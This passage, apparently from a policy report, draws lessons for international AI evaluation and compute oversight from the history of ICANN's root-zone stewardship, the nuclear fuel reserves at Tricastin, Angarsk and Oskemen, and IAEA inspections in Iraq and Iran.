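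Washington's allies then changed sides. On 28 September the British delegate, speaking for the EU, proposed government involvement in the root, and the American delegation immediately repeated that it would keep its role, according to ITU's *Cracks appear in Fortress Internet* (2005). The EU's fairly modest text, *Proposal for addition to Chair's paper Sub-Com A internet Governance* (2005), would have limited governments to questions of principle and excluded them from day-to-day operations. Iran's text went much further and would have put individual additions and deletions under the council's oversight.

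### Why the arrangement survived

On 7 November, nine days before the second summit opened in Tunis, US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez wrote to the British foreign secretary. They described the EU plan as a new structure of intergovernmental control and asked the EU to reconsider. McCarthy (2005), in *Read the letter that won the internet governance battle*, published the full text and reported that the EU never raised its plan again at the summit meetings. Unnamed European diplomats told him the letter had a significant effect.

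The letter probably mattered, but the opponents were also weak. They agreed that the American role was wrong but not on what should replace it. A majority of civil society groups preferred the model without a new overseer, according to ITU. Nobody could force the Commerce Department to end its contracts, so opponents could only persuade it or set up a rival root. In United Press International's *U.S. against U.N. Internet control* (2005), one specialist said people called a rival root the "nuclear option" because it would fragment the internet. Another thought it unlikely but "on the table".

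Other governments also had little to complain about in practice. A draft for the summit thanked the single government that authorised root changes for the way it had handled the task. The WSIS Executive Secretariat's *Compilation of comments received on the Chair's Paper (DT/10), Chapter Three* (2005) records that Uganda wanted to call the appreciation "profound", even though it also asked for international management of the root servers. Diplomats give thanks easily, but a draft would probably not have thanked a host that had been deleting its enemies' domains.

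The World Summit on the Information Society in Tunis accepted that the existing arrangements had "worked effectively". It also declared that all governments should have an equal role and that countries should stay out of decisions about one another's domains. The new Internet Governance Forum could discuss these issues but could not overrule ICANN or NTIA. The United States therefore kept its veto, although this was hard to reconcile with the principles the summit had declared.

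### The handover

The American government had called its role temporary from the start, and in a June 1998 policy statement it committed to letting the private sector take over the naming system. In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would finally do so. Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance had accelerated the plan, according to Nextgov's *U.S. sets date to cede control of key internet function* (2016). The revelations gave other countries a reason to distrust anything the United States controlled, even though the surveillance had little to do with the root.

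NTIA set four conditions for a successor arrangement:

- It had to support the multistakeholder model, in which companies, engineers, users and governments make policy together.
- It had to keep the naming system secure and stable.
- It had to meet the needs of the organisations that used ICANN's services.
- It had to keep the internet open.

NTIA also ruled out any successor led by governments or by an intergovernmental organisation. The United States would give up its veto only if neither China nor the UN could acquire it. Both American parties supported this condition. According to reactions collected by ICANN (2014), Congress had passed resolutions in favour of the multistakeholder model, and one legislator insisted that the contract should under no circumstances go to a government.

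ICANN then needed another way to restrain its board, since the Commerce Department could no longer threaten to give the contract to someone else. New bylaws gave that role to five groups. Four represent the managers of internet addresses, the managers of country domains, the interests behind other domains such as .com, and individual users. The fifth represents governments, which would have led the council in Iran's proposal. The groups can reject ICANN's budget or dismiss its board, but none can do either alone. Anyone whom ICANN harms by breaking its bylaws can also seek a binding decision from an independent panel.

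Opponents in Congress feared that the change would increase Russian and Chinese influence. Spending laws twice barred NTIA from using its money to give up its role, which helped to delay the handover beyond September 2015, when the contract was due to expire. In September 2016 Senator Ted Cruz and his allies tried and failed to extend the ban. Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas then sued, arguing among other things that the government was giving away public property without Congress's approval. On 30 September a federal judge in Texas refused to stop the handover, and the contract expired that night, as ICANN's *Stewardship of IANA Functions Transitions to Global Internet Community* (2016) announced on 1 October.

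### What stayed American

The process no longer requires the Commerce Department's approval, but most of the rest stayed in place. An affiliate of ICANN now does the work the contract covered, according to Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016). ICANN is still a Californian corporation headquartered in Los Angeles, and Verisign still edits the file.

| Question | 1998–2016 | Since October 2016 |
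|---|---|---|
| Who controls the site? | United States | United States |
| Who controls supplies and knowledge? | ICANN and Verisign; operators in several countries run the root servers | The same |
| Who pays and appoints? | Mainly fees on domain names; ICANN's groups fill most of the board, but Washington could move the contract | The same fees; the five groups can dismiss the board |
| Who can refuse or leave at low cost? | The United States could refuse any change | No government has a veto, but American courts and laws still bind ICANN |

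ICANN never received the host-country agreement that several of the 2005 proposals included, so it has no immunity from American courts. In 2014, victims of attacks who had won damages against Iran tried to seize Iran's .ir domain from ICANN to collect the money. An appeals court refused in August 2016, largely because the seizure would have harmed other internet users and ICANN itself. A host-country agreement would normally have kept the case out of court.

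ICANN also needs a licence from the US Treasury for some dealings with people under American sanctions. Moving to Geneva would have reduced this exposure but not ended it, because the United States can impose sanctions on organisations based abroad.

### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to punish Russia. In his reply on 2 March, ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, wrote that Ukraine wanted ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains, arrange the cancellation of security certificates for Russian sites and shut down root servers in Russia (Marby, 2022).

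Marby refused Ukraine's request. He wrote that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that acting alone against a country would permanently damage trust in the system, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask*. ICANN's role in managing a country's domain is mainly to check requests that come from that country. The organisation that allocates internet addresses in Europe refused a similar request about Russian addresses. Domain Incite thought Ukraine had misunderstood how limited ICANN's powers were.

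The refusal is good evidence that ICANN could resist public pressure to act for a country with strong American support. It is weaker evidence that ICANN was independent of the US government, because Washington had not ordered it to remove the domains. The US Treasury issued a licence that April exempting many internet communications from its sanctions on Russia.

A harder test would be an American law ordering ICANN to delete .ru. ICANN could challenge the law in court, but if it lost, its bylaws would not excuse it from obeying. Operators outside the United States could then publish a copy of the file that still included .ru. The .ru sites would work in some countries and fail in others, and people would have less reason to trust the American version.

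### Why other countries put up with it

Most root changes are clerical. When Brazil moves .br to new servers, no other country loses anything, and ICANN can check the request without deciding whether Brazil's government is good or dangerous. Some decisions are more political, and the United States used its influence in one of them without needing the Commerce Department's formal veto. In August 2005, after nearly 6,000 letters and emails of protest, the department asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography. ICANN later rejected the domain and approved it only in 2011, after an independent panel had found that ICANN had broken its own rules. Other governments had also objected to the domain, so it is unclear how much of the blame belongs to the United States.

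A split would also have hurt both the United States and the countries that left, though it would have hurt those countries more. The working group estimated that the internet had close to 1 billion users in 2004. If countries with 100 million of them had set up a rival root with new domains, a business that used only one of those domains would have been unreachable for 90% of the world's users. A business with a new domain in the old root might have lost the other 10%. Because anyone could copy the file, Washington had to assume that blatant abuse would lead to a rival root.

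AI testing meets few of these conditions. Running an agreed set of questions can become routine, but deciding that a model is too dangerous to release would cost its developer a great deal. The host would also be judging its own companies' competitors, while the United States had no rival to Brazil's .br domain. Abuse would be harder to detect when the weights and questions are secret, although other laboratories can repeat tests on models with published weights. If Washington and Beijing each ran an evaluator, both could keep working even if they reached opposite verdicts, whereas a split in the internet's root could stop websites from loading.

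Compute monitoring looks more like ICANN's work, because counting chips and updating a register are mostly clerical. But every country wants its domain in the root because nobody can find it otherwise, while the owner of a secret data centre gains by staying out of the register. A supplier could change that by selling chips only to registered sites, but this would give the supplier the kind of power other countries resented in the Commerce Department. Parts of the register would also have to stay secret for military reasons, so outsiders could not check it as easily as they check the root.

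The slow American handover is another reason for caution. The United States promised in 1998 to give up its role and took 18 years to do so, although the role was mostly procedural. China would have good reason to doubt an American promise to control an AI agency only temporarily, especially if that control protected an American lead in frontier models.

The part of AI oversight most like the internet's root is probably a public register of cryptographic commitments, which are short strings computed from developers' files. Every government could keep a complete copy, so if an American host altered an entry, Chinese officials could prove it by comparing the entry with their own copy. The United States could therefore host the register without anyone having to trust it much.

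## Nuclear fuel held in France, Russia and Kazakhstan

Unlike the internet's root file, nuclear fuel stored abroad can't be copied, so if the host refuses to release it, the country that needs it has to find another supplier or eventually shut down its reactors. France, Russia and Kazakhstan have each hosted enriched uranium for countries without enrichment plants, but gave them very different protection against a refusal.

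Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors run on, and enrichment raises that share. The low-enriched uranium in most power reactors contains 2% to 4.95%, while weapons-grade uranium contains at least 90%, according to Daily News Egypt's *Russia forms world's first nuclear fuel bank*. But by the industry's standard formula, enriching uranium to about 5% takes roughly three-quarters of the separation work needed to make it weapons-grade, and the same machines can do the rest. Governments that wanted to limit the spread of enrichment hoped that countries with a reliable foreign supply of fuel would see no reason to build these machines.

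### Iran's share of a French plant

Eurodif, a company that several states owned jointly, built its enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* counts Iran among the founders in 1973, but the contracts came slightly later. According to vLex's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Socit Eurodif*, France and Iran made a general agreement in 1974, and in February 1975 Iran agreed to lend the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion, which the French state guaranteed. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the plant's output. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment.

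Iran held its shares in Eurodif through Sofidif, a joint company with France. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a report that gives Sofidif 25% of Eurodif, France 28%, Italy 25%, and Belgium and Spain 11% each. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, so it owned 10% of Eurodif. France owned the other 60% of Sofidif, and if it decided how Sofidif voted, it controlled 53% of Eurodif. French law governed the plant, and only France had access to the technology. Arms Control Today points out that the other owners could therefore struggle to judge decisions such as whether to invest in new equipment.

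After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government had little interest in nuclear power. It cancelled the agreement and stopped paying in the year the plant began operating. Iran wanted its loan back with interest, and the French side wanted compensation for the cancelled orders. One court case, *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (published online in 2021), concerned whether Iran's immunity as a state prevented claimants from freezing the loan repayments that France owed. France repaid $330 million, and in May 1987 the Iranian parliament agreed to send the loan dispute to international arbitration, as MEES's *Financial and Banking News* reported.

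The French and Iranian foreign ministers were about to sign a settlement in Paris in July 1991 when Iran asked for enriched uranium after all, and the signing fell through, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. The two countries settled at the end of the year. Iran received $1.6 billion in total for the loan and interest, and French firms got compensation, partly from an export insurer. US consumer prices had risen by about 150% since 1975, so the $1.6 billion bought less than the original $1 billion would have in 1975.

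Eurodif never delivered fuel to Iran. France had a fairly good legal case, since Iran had cancelled its order and stopped paying. France also maintained that the contract had expired in 1990. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs later explained that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. But Iran was already under Western sanctions by then, so France also had political reasons to refuse.

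Iran kept its indirect 10% stake in a plant that would not supply it. According to Arms Control Today, Iran has since cited the affair as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that it must enrich uranium itself, though this leaves out Iran's own cancellation. The affair shows that part-ownership is worth little if the host controls deliveries and no longer wants to make them.

### Angarsk: Russian fuel, released by an international official

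Russia later offered Iran a joint enrichment venture on Russian soil, and Arms Control Today suggested that the Eurodif affair might explain Iran's reluctance to accept. In January 2006 President Vladimir Putin proposed international centres that would sell enrichment to any interested country. Russia and Kazakhstan founded the first at Angarsk in Siberia in 2007, and Armenia and Ukraine joined later.

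The Angarsk centre has much in common with Eurodif. It is a company under Russian law, and Russia planned to keep at least half the shares plus one, according to Yudin (2011), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. The founding agreement forbids Russia from sharing enrichment technology with its partners. The centre had no enrichment plant and instead reserved capacity at the Russian plant on the site, enough to refuel five or six large reactors a year. Ukraine, which had 15 reactors, got a 10% stake in October 2010. It could claim a tenth of the reserved capacity, or about half of one reactor's needs. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a little over 11 years later, and a minority stake in a Russian company offers little protection in that situation.

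The centre also stores a separate reserve open to any eligible member of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna. The reserve holds 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium as a chemical compound, enough for about two full loads of a large reactor. It was worth around $300 million in early 2011. Russia provided the uranium and pays for its storage and inspection.

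Suppose an exporter stops supplying South Africa because of a political quarrel. South Africa asks the IAEA's Director General for fuel from Angarsk and explains what happened. He has to check four things:

- The interruption has no technical or commercial cause.
- An inspection agreement covers South Africa's peaceful nuclear activities.
- The latest inspection report concludes that South Africa has not diverted declared nuclear material.
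- The IAEA's board is not considering any inspection problem there.

South Africa then promises to use the fuel only to generate electricity, and not to re-export it or enrich it further without the IAEA's consent. The Director General notifies Russia, which has to issue the licences and deliver the uranium to the port of St Petersburg. The IAEA takes ownership of the uranium there and immediately passes it to South Africa, which pays the market price.

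The board does not vote on the request, so the exporter's government can't use a board seat to block it. Russia has no formal veto either, but it owns the uranium until the handover and controls the railway and the port. If it delayed the licences, the agreement would entitle the IAEA only to consultations. Either side can end the agreement with a year's notice, and Russia would keep any uranium not yet handed over.

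The rule about commercial causes is hard to apply. Carnegie Endowment (2009) doubted that the Director General could judge why a supply had stopped, because the IAEA doesn't know the terms of private fuel contracts. It was discussing the planned IAEA fuel bank, but the objection also applies to Angarsk. If such a rule had applied in 1991, Iran could have called the French refusal political, and France could have replied that the contract had expired. The Director General would then have had to interpret a disputed contract between two governments.

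### Oskemen: international fuel in a Kazakh warehouse

The IAEA's own fuel bank is at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million for it in 2006 on condition that the IAEA approved the plan and its members added $100 million. The IAEA's board couldn't agree in time, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative repeatedly extended its deadline until the board approved the bank in December 2010.

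The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان*, gives the contributions as follows.

| Donor | Contribution, US$ million |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat Initiative (money from the investor Warren Buffett) | 50 |
| United States | 49.54 |
| European Union | about 32 |
| United Arab Emirates | 10 |
| Kuwait | 10 |
| Norway | 5 |
| Kazakhstan | 0.4 |

These add up to about $157 million, although Al Bayan puts the total at $150 million. The EU made its pledge in euros, so its value in dollars varied. The money should cover 20 years of operation.

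Kazakhstan's main contribution was the site, which no other country had offered by the end of 2010. It charges the IAEA one euro a year for storage and pays for the electricity, heating and local staff. Its energy minister, Kanat Bozumbayev, told Power Technology that hosting brought no financial benefit but would raise the country's standing.

The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed the host agreement in August 2015, and Kazakhstan published the text in *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016). The IAEA owns the uranium, and no Kazakh court, ministry or parliament may search or seize it. Kazakh officials need the Director General's consent to reach it, except for safety inspections and emergencies, and the operator must record every visit. The IAEA can add its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment. If a dispute can't be settled by negotiation, it goes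 to three arbitrators. If one side refuses to choose an arbitrator, the President of the International Court of Justice can choose one after six months.

These protections are much stronger than those at Angarsk, but Kazakhstan still supplies the guards, the operating company and the nuclear safety rules. It can also leave the agreement fairly cheaply. The agreement runs for ten years from January 2017 and renews automatically unless one side gives at least a year's notice. If Kazakhstan lets it expire, the IAEA has to pay to move the fuel abroad. Kazakhstan pays only if its own breach forces the move.

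In late 2019 the French company Orano and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom delivered 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough for one full load of a large reactor. It was the largest purchase the IAEA had ever made, according to The Times of Central Asia. As at Angarsk, the Director General decides whether to release the fuel, and the conditions are similar. A country must also have failed to get fuel on the market, from another government or by any other means, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*.

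Kazakhstan has no access to the open sea, so to move its fuel out the IAEA needed transit agreements with Russia, which signed in June 2015, and China, which signed in April 2017. Sergei Kirienko, the head of Rosatom, signed the Russian agreement, according to Rosatom's *IAEA experts visited AECP and IUEC* (2015). Rosatom is the state company that sells Russian enriched uranium abroad, so a customer it cut off for political reasons might need Russian railways to carry the replacement fuel from Oskemen. The route through China is a useful backup unless China sides with Russia. A route across the Caspian Sea could avoid both countries but would require new agreements.

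| Question | Eurodif | Angarsk reserve | Oskemen bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the site? | France | Russia | Kazakhstan, but the IAEA controls access to the fuel |
| Who controls supplies and knowledge? | France | Russia | French and Kazakh companies supplied the fuel; Russia and China control the main routes |
| Who pays and appoints? | Shareholders, with France the largest | Russia pays; the IAEA's head decides on releases | Donors and Kazakhstan pay; the IAEA's head decides on releases |
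| Who can refuse or leave at low cost? | France kept the plant after refusing Iran | Russia can leave with a year's notice and keep the fuel | Kazakhstan can leave every ten years, without the fuel |

### Two reserves that nobody seems to have used

Neither reserve appears ever to have supplied a reactor. In January 2026 the Kazakh newspaper Kazakhstanskaya Pravda still reported 90 tonnes in 60 containers at Oskemen, the same amount that arrived in 2019 (*Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений*). There is no public record of a release from Angarsk either.

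The reserves have had no customers, partly because the conditions for using them are so narrow. They are a last resort, and their fuel is sold at the market price, so a country with any other supplier has no reason to apply. They are also small. Oskemen holds enough fuel for one large reactor and Angarsk enough for two. The lack of customers suggests that ordinary trade has mostly worked. But nobody knows whether Russia would license a shipment to a country it was trying to punish, because no Director General has had to ask.

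It is even harder to tell whether the reserves discouraged anyone from enriching uranium. A country that didn't build an enrichment plant might have decided against it anyway, because enrichment is expensive and a few reactors don't justify it. Iran kept enriching, and Al Bayan reports that the IAEA estimated its stock at about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Iran was a poor candidate for the reserves in any case, because its nuclear programme was already before the IAEA's board when the reserves were set up. The Nuclear Threat Initiative acknowledges that countries such as Iran may not regard the IAEA or its Director General as objective. The board can't veto a release of fuel, but it can exclude a country in practice by keeping an inspection problem open.

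In 2026 Kazakhstan was discussed as a possible custodian of Iran's uranium stockpile, RFE/RL reported. The fuel bank in Kazakhstan could not take the stockpile under its host agreement, which covers only uranium enriched up to 4.95%. Specialists told Al Bayan that the plan would need a separate legal framework, new storage and new funding.

### Why some developing countries objected

When Russia asked the IAEA's board to approve the Angarsk reserve in November 2009, 23 members voted in favour, 8 voted against and 3 abstained. Many developing countries feared that such schemes would restrict their right under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to peaceful nuclear technology. They already had fewer rights than the five states the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, and they did not want a small group of exporters to control their fuel too.

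Some early proposals gave them good reason to worry. An American plan and one from six supplier states would have restricted participants' right to develop enrichment. The draft agreement for the Angarsk centre also admitted only countries without enrichment plants, but Russia removed this condition after Kazakhstan, South Africa, Argentina and others made clear that they would not give up the option of enrichment. Wealthy countries such as Australia and Canada took the same position.

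The reserves don't formally require any country to give up enrichment, but they make enrichment harder to justify. According to Al Bayan, Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, sees this as the Oskemen bank's real value, because a country that wants its own plant has to explain why it would pay for one when fuel is available. A government that wants to keep the option open would see having to explain this as pressure. Iran's ambassador called the eligibility rules of a separate British fuel guarantee "discriminative", according to GPS Daily's *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel assurance proposal*.

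### Shared computing facilities

Belfield's proposed AI partnership would put American allies in much the same position as Eurodif's shareholders, since they would help pay for data centres that the US controls. An ally that fell out with the US might get its money back in court, but by then it could have gone years without the computing power.

Computing time is also harder to protect than fuel. A country that expects trouble can buy uranium early and store it at home for decades, but it can't store computing time. Suppose Chile owns a tenth of a data centre in Texas and is using its share to test a new model. If the operator blocks Chile's account, the test stops immediately. Chile keeps only what it has already copied home, such as results, test software and any models it is allowed to hold.

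An international body could avoid part of this problem by owning the chips itself, as the IAEA owns the uranium at Oskemen. The host agreement there is a good model for immunity, access records and arbitration. But the fuel bank is a 900-square-metre warehouse that uses little electricity. A centre with 48,000 H100-class chips, enough for the ten training-run checks considered earlier, would need about 65 megawatts. Kazakhstan promised that in a shortage it would protect the fuel bank's services as it would those of its most important state institutions, a promise that would be much harder to keep for a data centre in a cold winter.

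The chips would also need replacing every few years. The uranium that reached Oskemen in 2019 is still as useful, but a data centre full of 2019 chips would be badly outdated for testing frontier models. Each replacement would need new export licences, probably from the United States. Kazakhstan has been trying to stay in both the American and the Chinese AI groups, and Washington could use each round of licensing to demand that it choose between them.

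The release procedure may be the most useful part to copy. States could agree in advance when an evaluator is entitled to emergency computing time, and let the head of the facility grant it without a vote. They should choose conditions that the head can easily check from the records, such as an evaluator having lost access for 14 days. The conditions should not depend on whether access was lost for political reasons, because France and Iran could have argued about a question like that for years.

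## The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which owns the uranium at Oskemen, is better known for its inspectors. It has inspection agreements with about 190 countries, and Belfield, Bill Gates and many others have taken it as a model for AI. It is based in Vienna, Austria, a neutral country with no nuclear weapons or nuclear power. But it is much weaker than the body the United States proposed in 1946, and it hardly inspects the countries that have nuclear weapons.

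### The American plan of 1946

At the start of 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. The State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how an international body could control the technology. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) concluded that inspection would fail if governments kept their own nuclear plants. The same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material, so inspectors would have to watch them constantly and guess what each government intended.

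*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could run only the safer reactors themselves. Cheating would then be easier to prove. An inspector who found a government's enrichment plant would not need to show that it was for bombs, because any such plant would be illegal.

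The authority would spread its plants and stocks among several countries. If one host seized the plant on its territory, the others would still have similar plants on theirs. The plan therefore did not depend on finding a neutral host that everyone trusted.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), to a UN commission that June. Evatt's report to the Australian government, *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, lists five violations for which Baruch wanted "immediate and certain" penalties. They included having a bomb illegally, seizing one of the authority's plants and interfering with its work. Under the plan, no great power could use its veto to escape punishment. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many delegates privately called this "unrealistic".

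Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which every country would first give up atomic weapons and destroy its stock within three months, and only then would governments discuss controls. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* explains that Moscow also objected to losing its veto and expected the West to dominate the authority. Stalin was building his own bomb in any case. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he followed the talks closely but did not necessarily want an agreement.

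Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. The American plan would have opened Soviet uranium deposits to foreigners while the United States kept its bombs until the authority was working. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered regular inspection of national nuclear programmes, including its own and the American one. The United States and its allies rejected this as inadequate. Twenty years later the United States supported a treaty with fairly similar inspections, but these did not cover its own programme or the Soviet one.

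### A smaller agency in a neutral capital

President Dwight Eisenhower tried a more modest approach in December 1953, proposing an agency that would collect nuclear material from American and Soviet stocks and distribute it for peaceful uses. The United States later pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Such unequal contributions could not shrink both arsenals, and that part of the plan failed. But the negotiations produced a statute, which a conference of 82 states completed in October 1956, and the agency opened the following year.

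Vienna, Geneva, Copenhagen and Rio de Janeiro competed for the agency's headquarters. Austria had regained its independence and declared its neutrality in 1955, after ten years of occupation by the four victorious powers. It wanted the agency as a sign of its new status, and its position between the two blocs made it acceptable to both Washington and Moscow. According to Fischer, the agency also expected to store large amounts of nuclear material, which suggested a neutral site on the East–West frontier. No such store opened in Austria, and the agency got its fuel bank, in Kazakhstan, only six decades later. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* describes the choice of city as under-examined, so there may have been other motives.

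The agency did not need Austrian expertise. The University of Vienna's *Austria and the IAEA* places the country "on the margins of global nuclear history". In a 1978 referendum, Austrians voted against starting up their only nuclear power station, while hosting an agency required by its statute to promote nuclear energy.

A board of 35 states makes most of the important decisions. Each year the outgoing board selects the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, along with the most advanced member from each region not represented among those ten. The annual conference of all members elects the other 22 for two-year terms. India devised the original formula in 1956, and it has in effect given the leading nuclear countries permanent seats. South Africa lost its seat in 1977 and got it back in 1995.

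No state has a veto on the agency's board, which decides most questions by a simple majority of the votes cast. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, by contrast, the United States or China could block any decision.

All members contribute to the regular budget, and the United States pays about a quarter of it. The board prepares the budget, and the conference can only approve it or send it back. When Fischer wrote in the 1990s, the conference had never sent one back. The board also appoints the Director General, subject to the conference's approval. In 2005 Mohamed ElBaradei won a third term although the United States had at first opposed him. He had disputed American claims about Iraq's nuclear programme before the 2003 invasion.

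| Question | Plan of 1946 | Agency since 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the site? | The authority would run dangerous plants in several countries | Austria hosts the headquarters; states keep their own plants |
| Who controls supplies and knowledge? | The authority | States and companies; a few governments supply most of the intelligence |
| Who pays and appoints? | Left for negotiation | All members pay; the board appoints the head |
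| Who can refuse or leave at low cost? | No state could veto its punishment | Inspected states can refuse entry if a permanent member of the Security Council protects them |

### How an inspection works

At first the agency could inspect only projects it had assisted or those covered by an agreement whose parties had requested inspections. At the 1956 conference, Thailand proposed that any state could also invite inspectors to its own nuclear activities. Fischer recalls that cynical delegates thought this naive because no sensible government would ask for inspectors. The proposal later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons agree to put all their nuclear material under the agency's checks, known as safeguards.

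Suppose South Korea opens a new fuel factory. It declares the factory to the agency, hands over the design and reports how much uranium is there. Inspectors compare the design with the building, then check the uranium with a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the factory starts the year with 2,000 kilograms, receives 500, ships 480 and ends with 2,017, three kilograms are missing. They may be stuck in pipes, or they may never have existed, since every measurement has some error. If a large plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, and the agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. The chip-time calculation for AI has the same weakness, since a small error in the utilisation figure can hide a large training run.

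The agency uses seals and cameras between inspections. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records what happens near it. Inspectors then read the records, weigh containers and take samples. The statute gives them access "at all times to all places and data" that the agreement covers, but the inspected state can reject individual inspectors. In 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced inspectors.

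If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who reports it to the board. The board decides whether the state has failed to comply and, if so, informs all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country. Sanctions need nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

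| Step | Who can obstruct it | What Austria can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The inspected state, by leaving something out | Almost nothing |
| Accounting | The inspected state, by falsifying records | Security of the files in Vienna |
| Seals and cameras | The inspected state, by removing them or keeping the recordings | Security of data sent to Vienna |
| Inspection | The inspected state, by refusing entry | Inspectors' travel and the analysis of samples |
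| Board finding | A majority of the board | Delegates' visas and the meeting rooms |
| Referral and sanctions | The board, by delaying its report; then the permanent members | Nothing |

The laboratories are Austria's most useful contribution. In 1992, analysis of samples from North Korea helped show that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. Austria could have held up those samples at customs, but it could not have made North Korea open a site. The agency's location in Vienna made no difference in 1993, when North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste stores.

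### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1980s, inspectors visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the fuel in place. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were working on a bomb programme, some of them in other buildings on the same site. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, Iraq was installing large electromagnetic machines to enrich uranium.

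The accounts were accurate but covered only what Iraq had declared. Inspectors had no routine right to enter other buildings. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had no intelligence service to identify suspicious sites and had never used this power to look for a secret one. It learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when the Security Council gave it and a special commission much wider powers.

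The agency then began asking governments to report new plants as soon as they decided to build them. The old rule required the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The board also approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997, which a country can add to its existing agreement. It made four main changes:

- The country declares much more, including uranium mines, factories for centrifuge parts and the use of every building on a nuclear site.
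- Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site.
- They can take dust samples at these places, and even tiny particles may reveal secret enrichment.
- They receive visas for repeated visits, so a consulate cannot delay each trip.

With these rights, inspectors could have entered the other buildings at Tuwaitha within hours. Tarmiya would have been harder, because someone would first have had to suspect the site. The agency still depends heavily on satellite images and tips from governments to find hidden sites, and the great powers have the best-equipped intelligence services.

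The protocol is also voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it. Iran applied the protocol until 2006 and again under its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, then stopped in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that without the protocol the agency cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material.

### Iran from 2005 to the bombing

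In September 2005 the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by concealing nuclear work for many years. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, with Russia and China voting in favour. The Council told Iran to stop enrichment and imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran refused. The sanctions did not stop the programme but probably helped to produce the 2015 deal, which limited enrichment to 3.67%. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limits.

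After February 2021 Iran let some of the agency's cameras run but kept the recordings. According to Crisis Group, the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the board later that year that the agency was losing confidence that it could track the equipment and material the cameras covered.

On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance, mainly because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The next day Israel started bombing Iran, including its nuclear facilities, and the United States joined on 22 June. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, writes that Israel used the finding as a justification for war. The vote can hardly have caused the attack, which must have taken months to prepare.

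It was a poor argument. Alvira points out that governments have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance, and that a finding of non-compliance does not prove a weapons programme. It means only that a state has broken its inspection agreement, which can happen when a report is missing. An AI agency would face the same danger if it found an undeclared data centre and a rival government treated the finding as proof of an imminent threat.

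By the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the arrangement in November, on the day the agency's board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

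The agency estimates that Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235 before the first attacks. Its benchmark for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so the stock would be enough for about ten if enriched further. The agency no longer knows how much is left or where all of it is. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared shortly before the war.

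### Is the agency biased?

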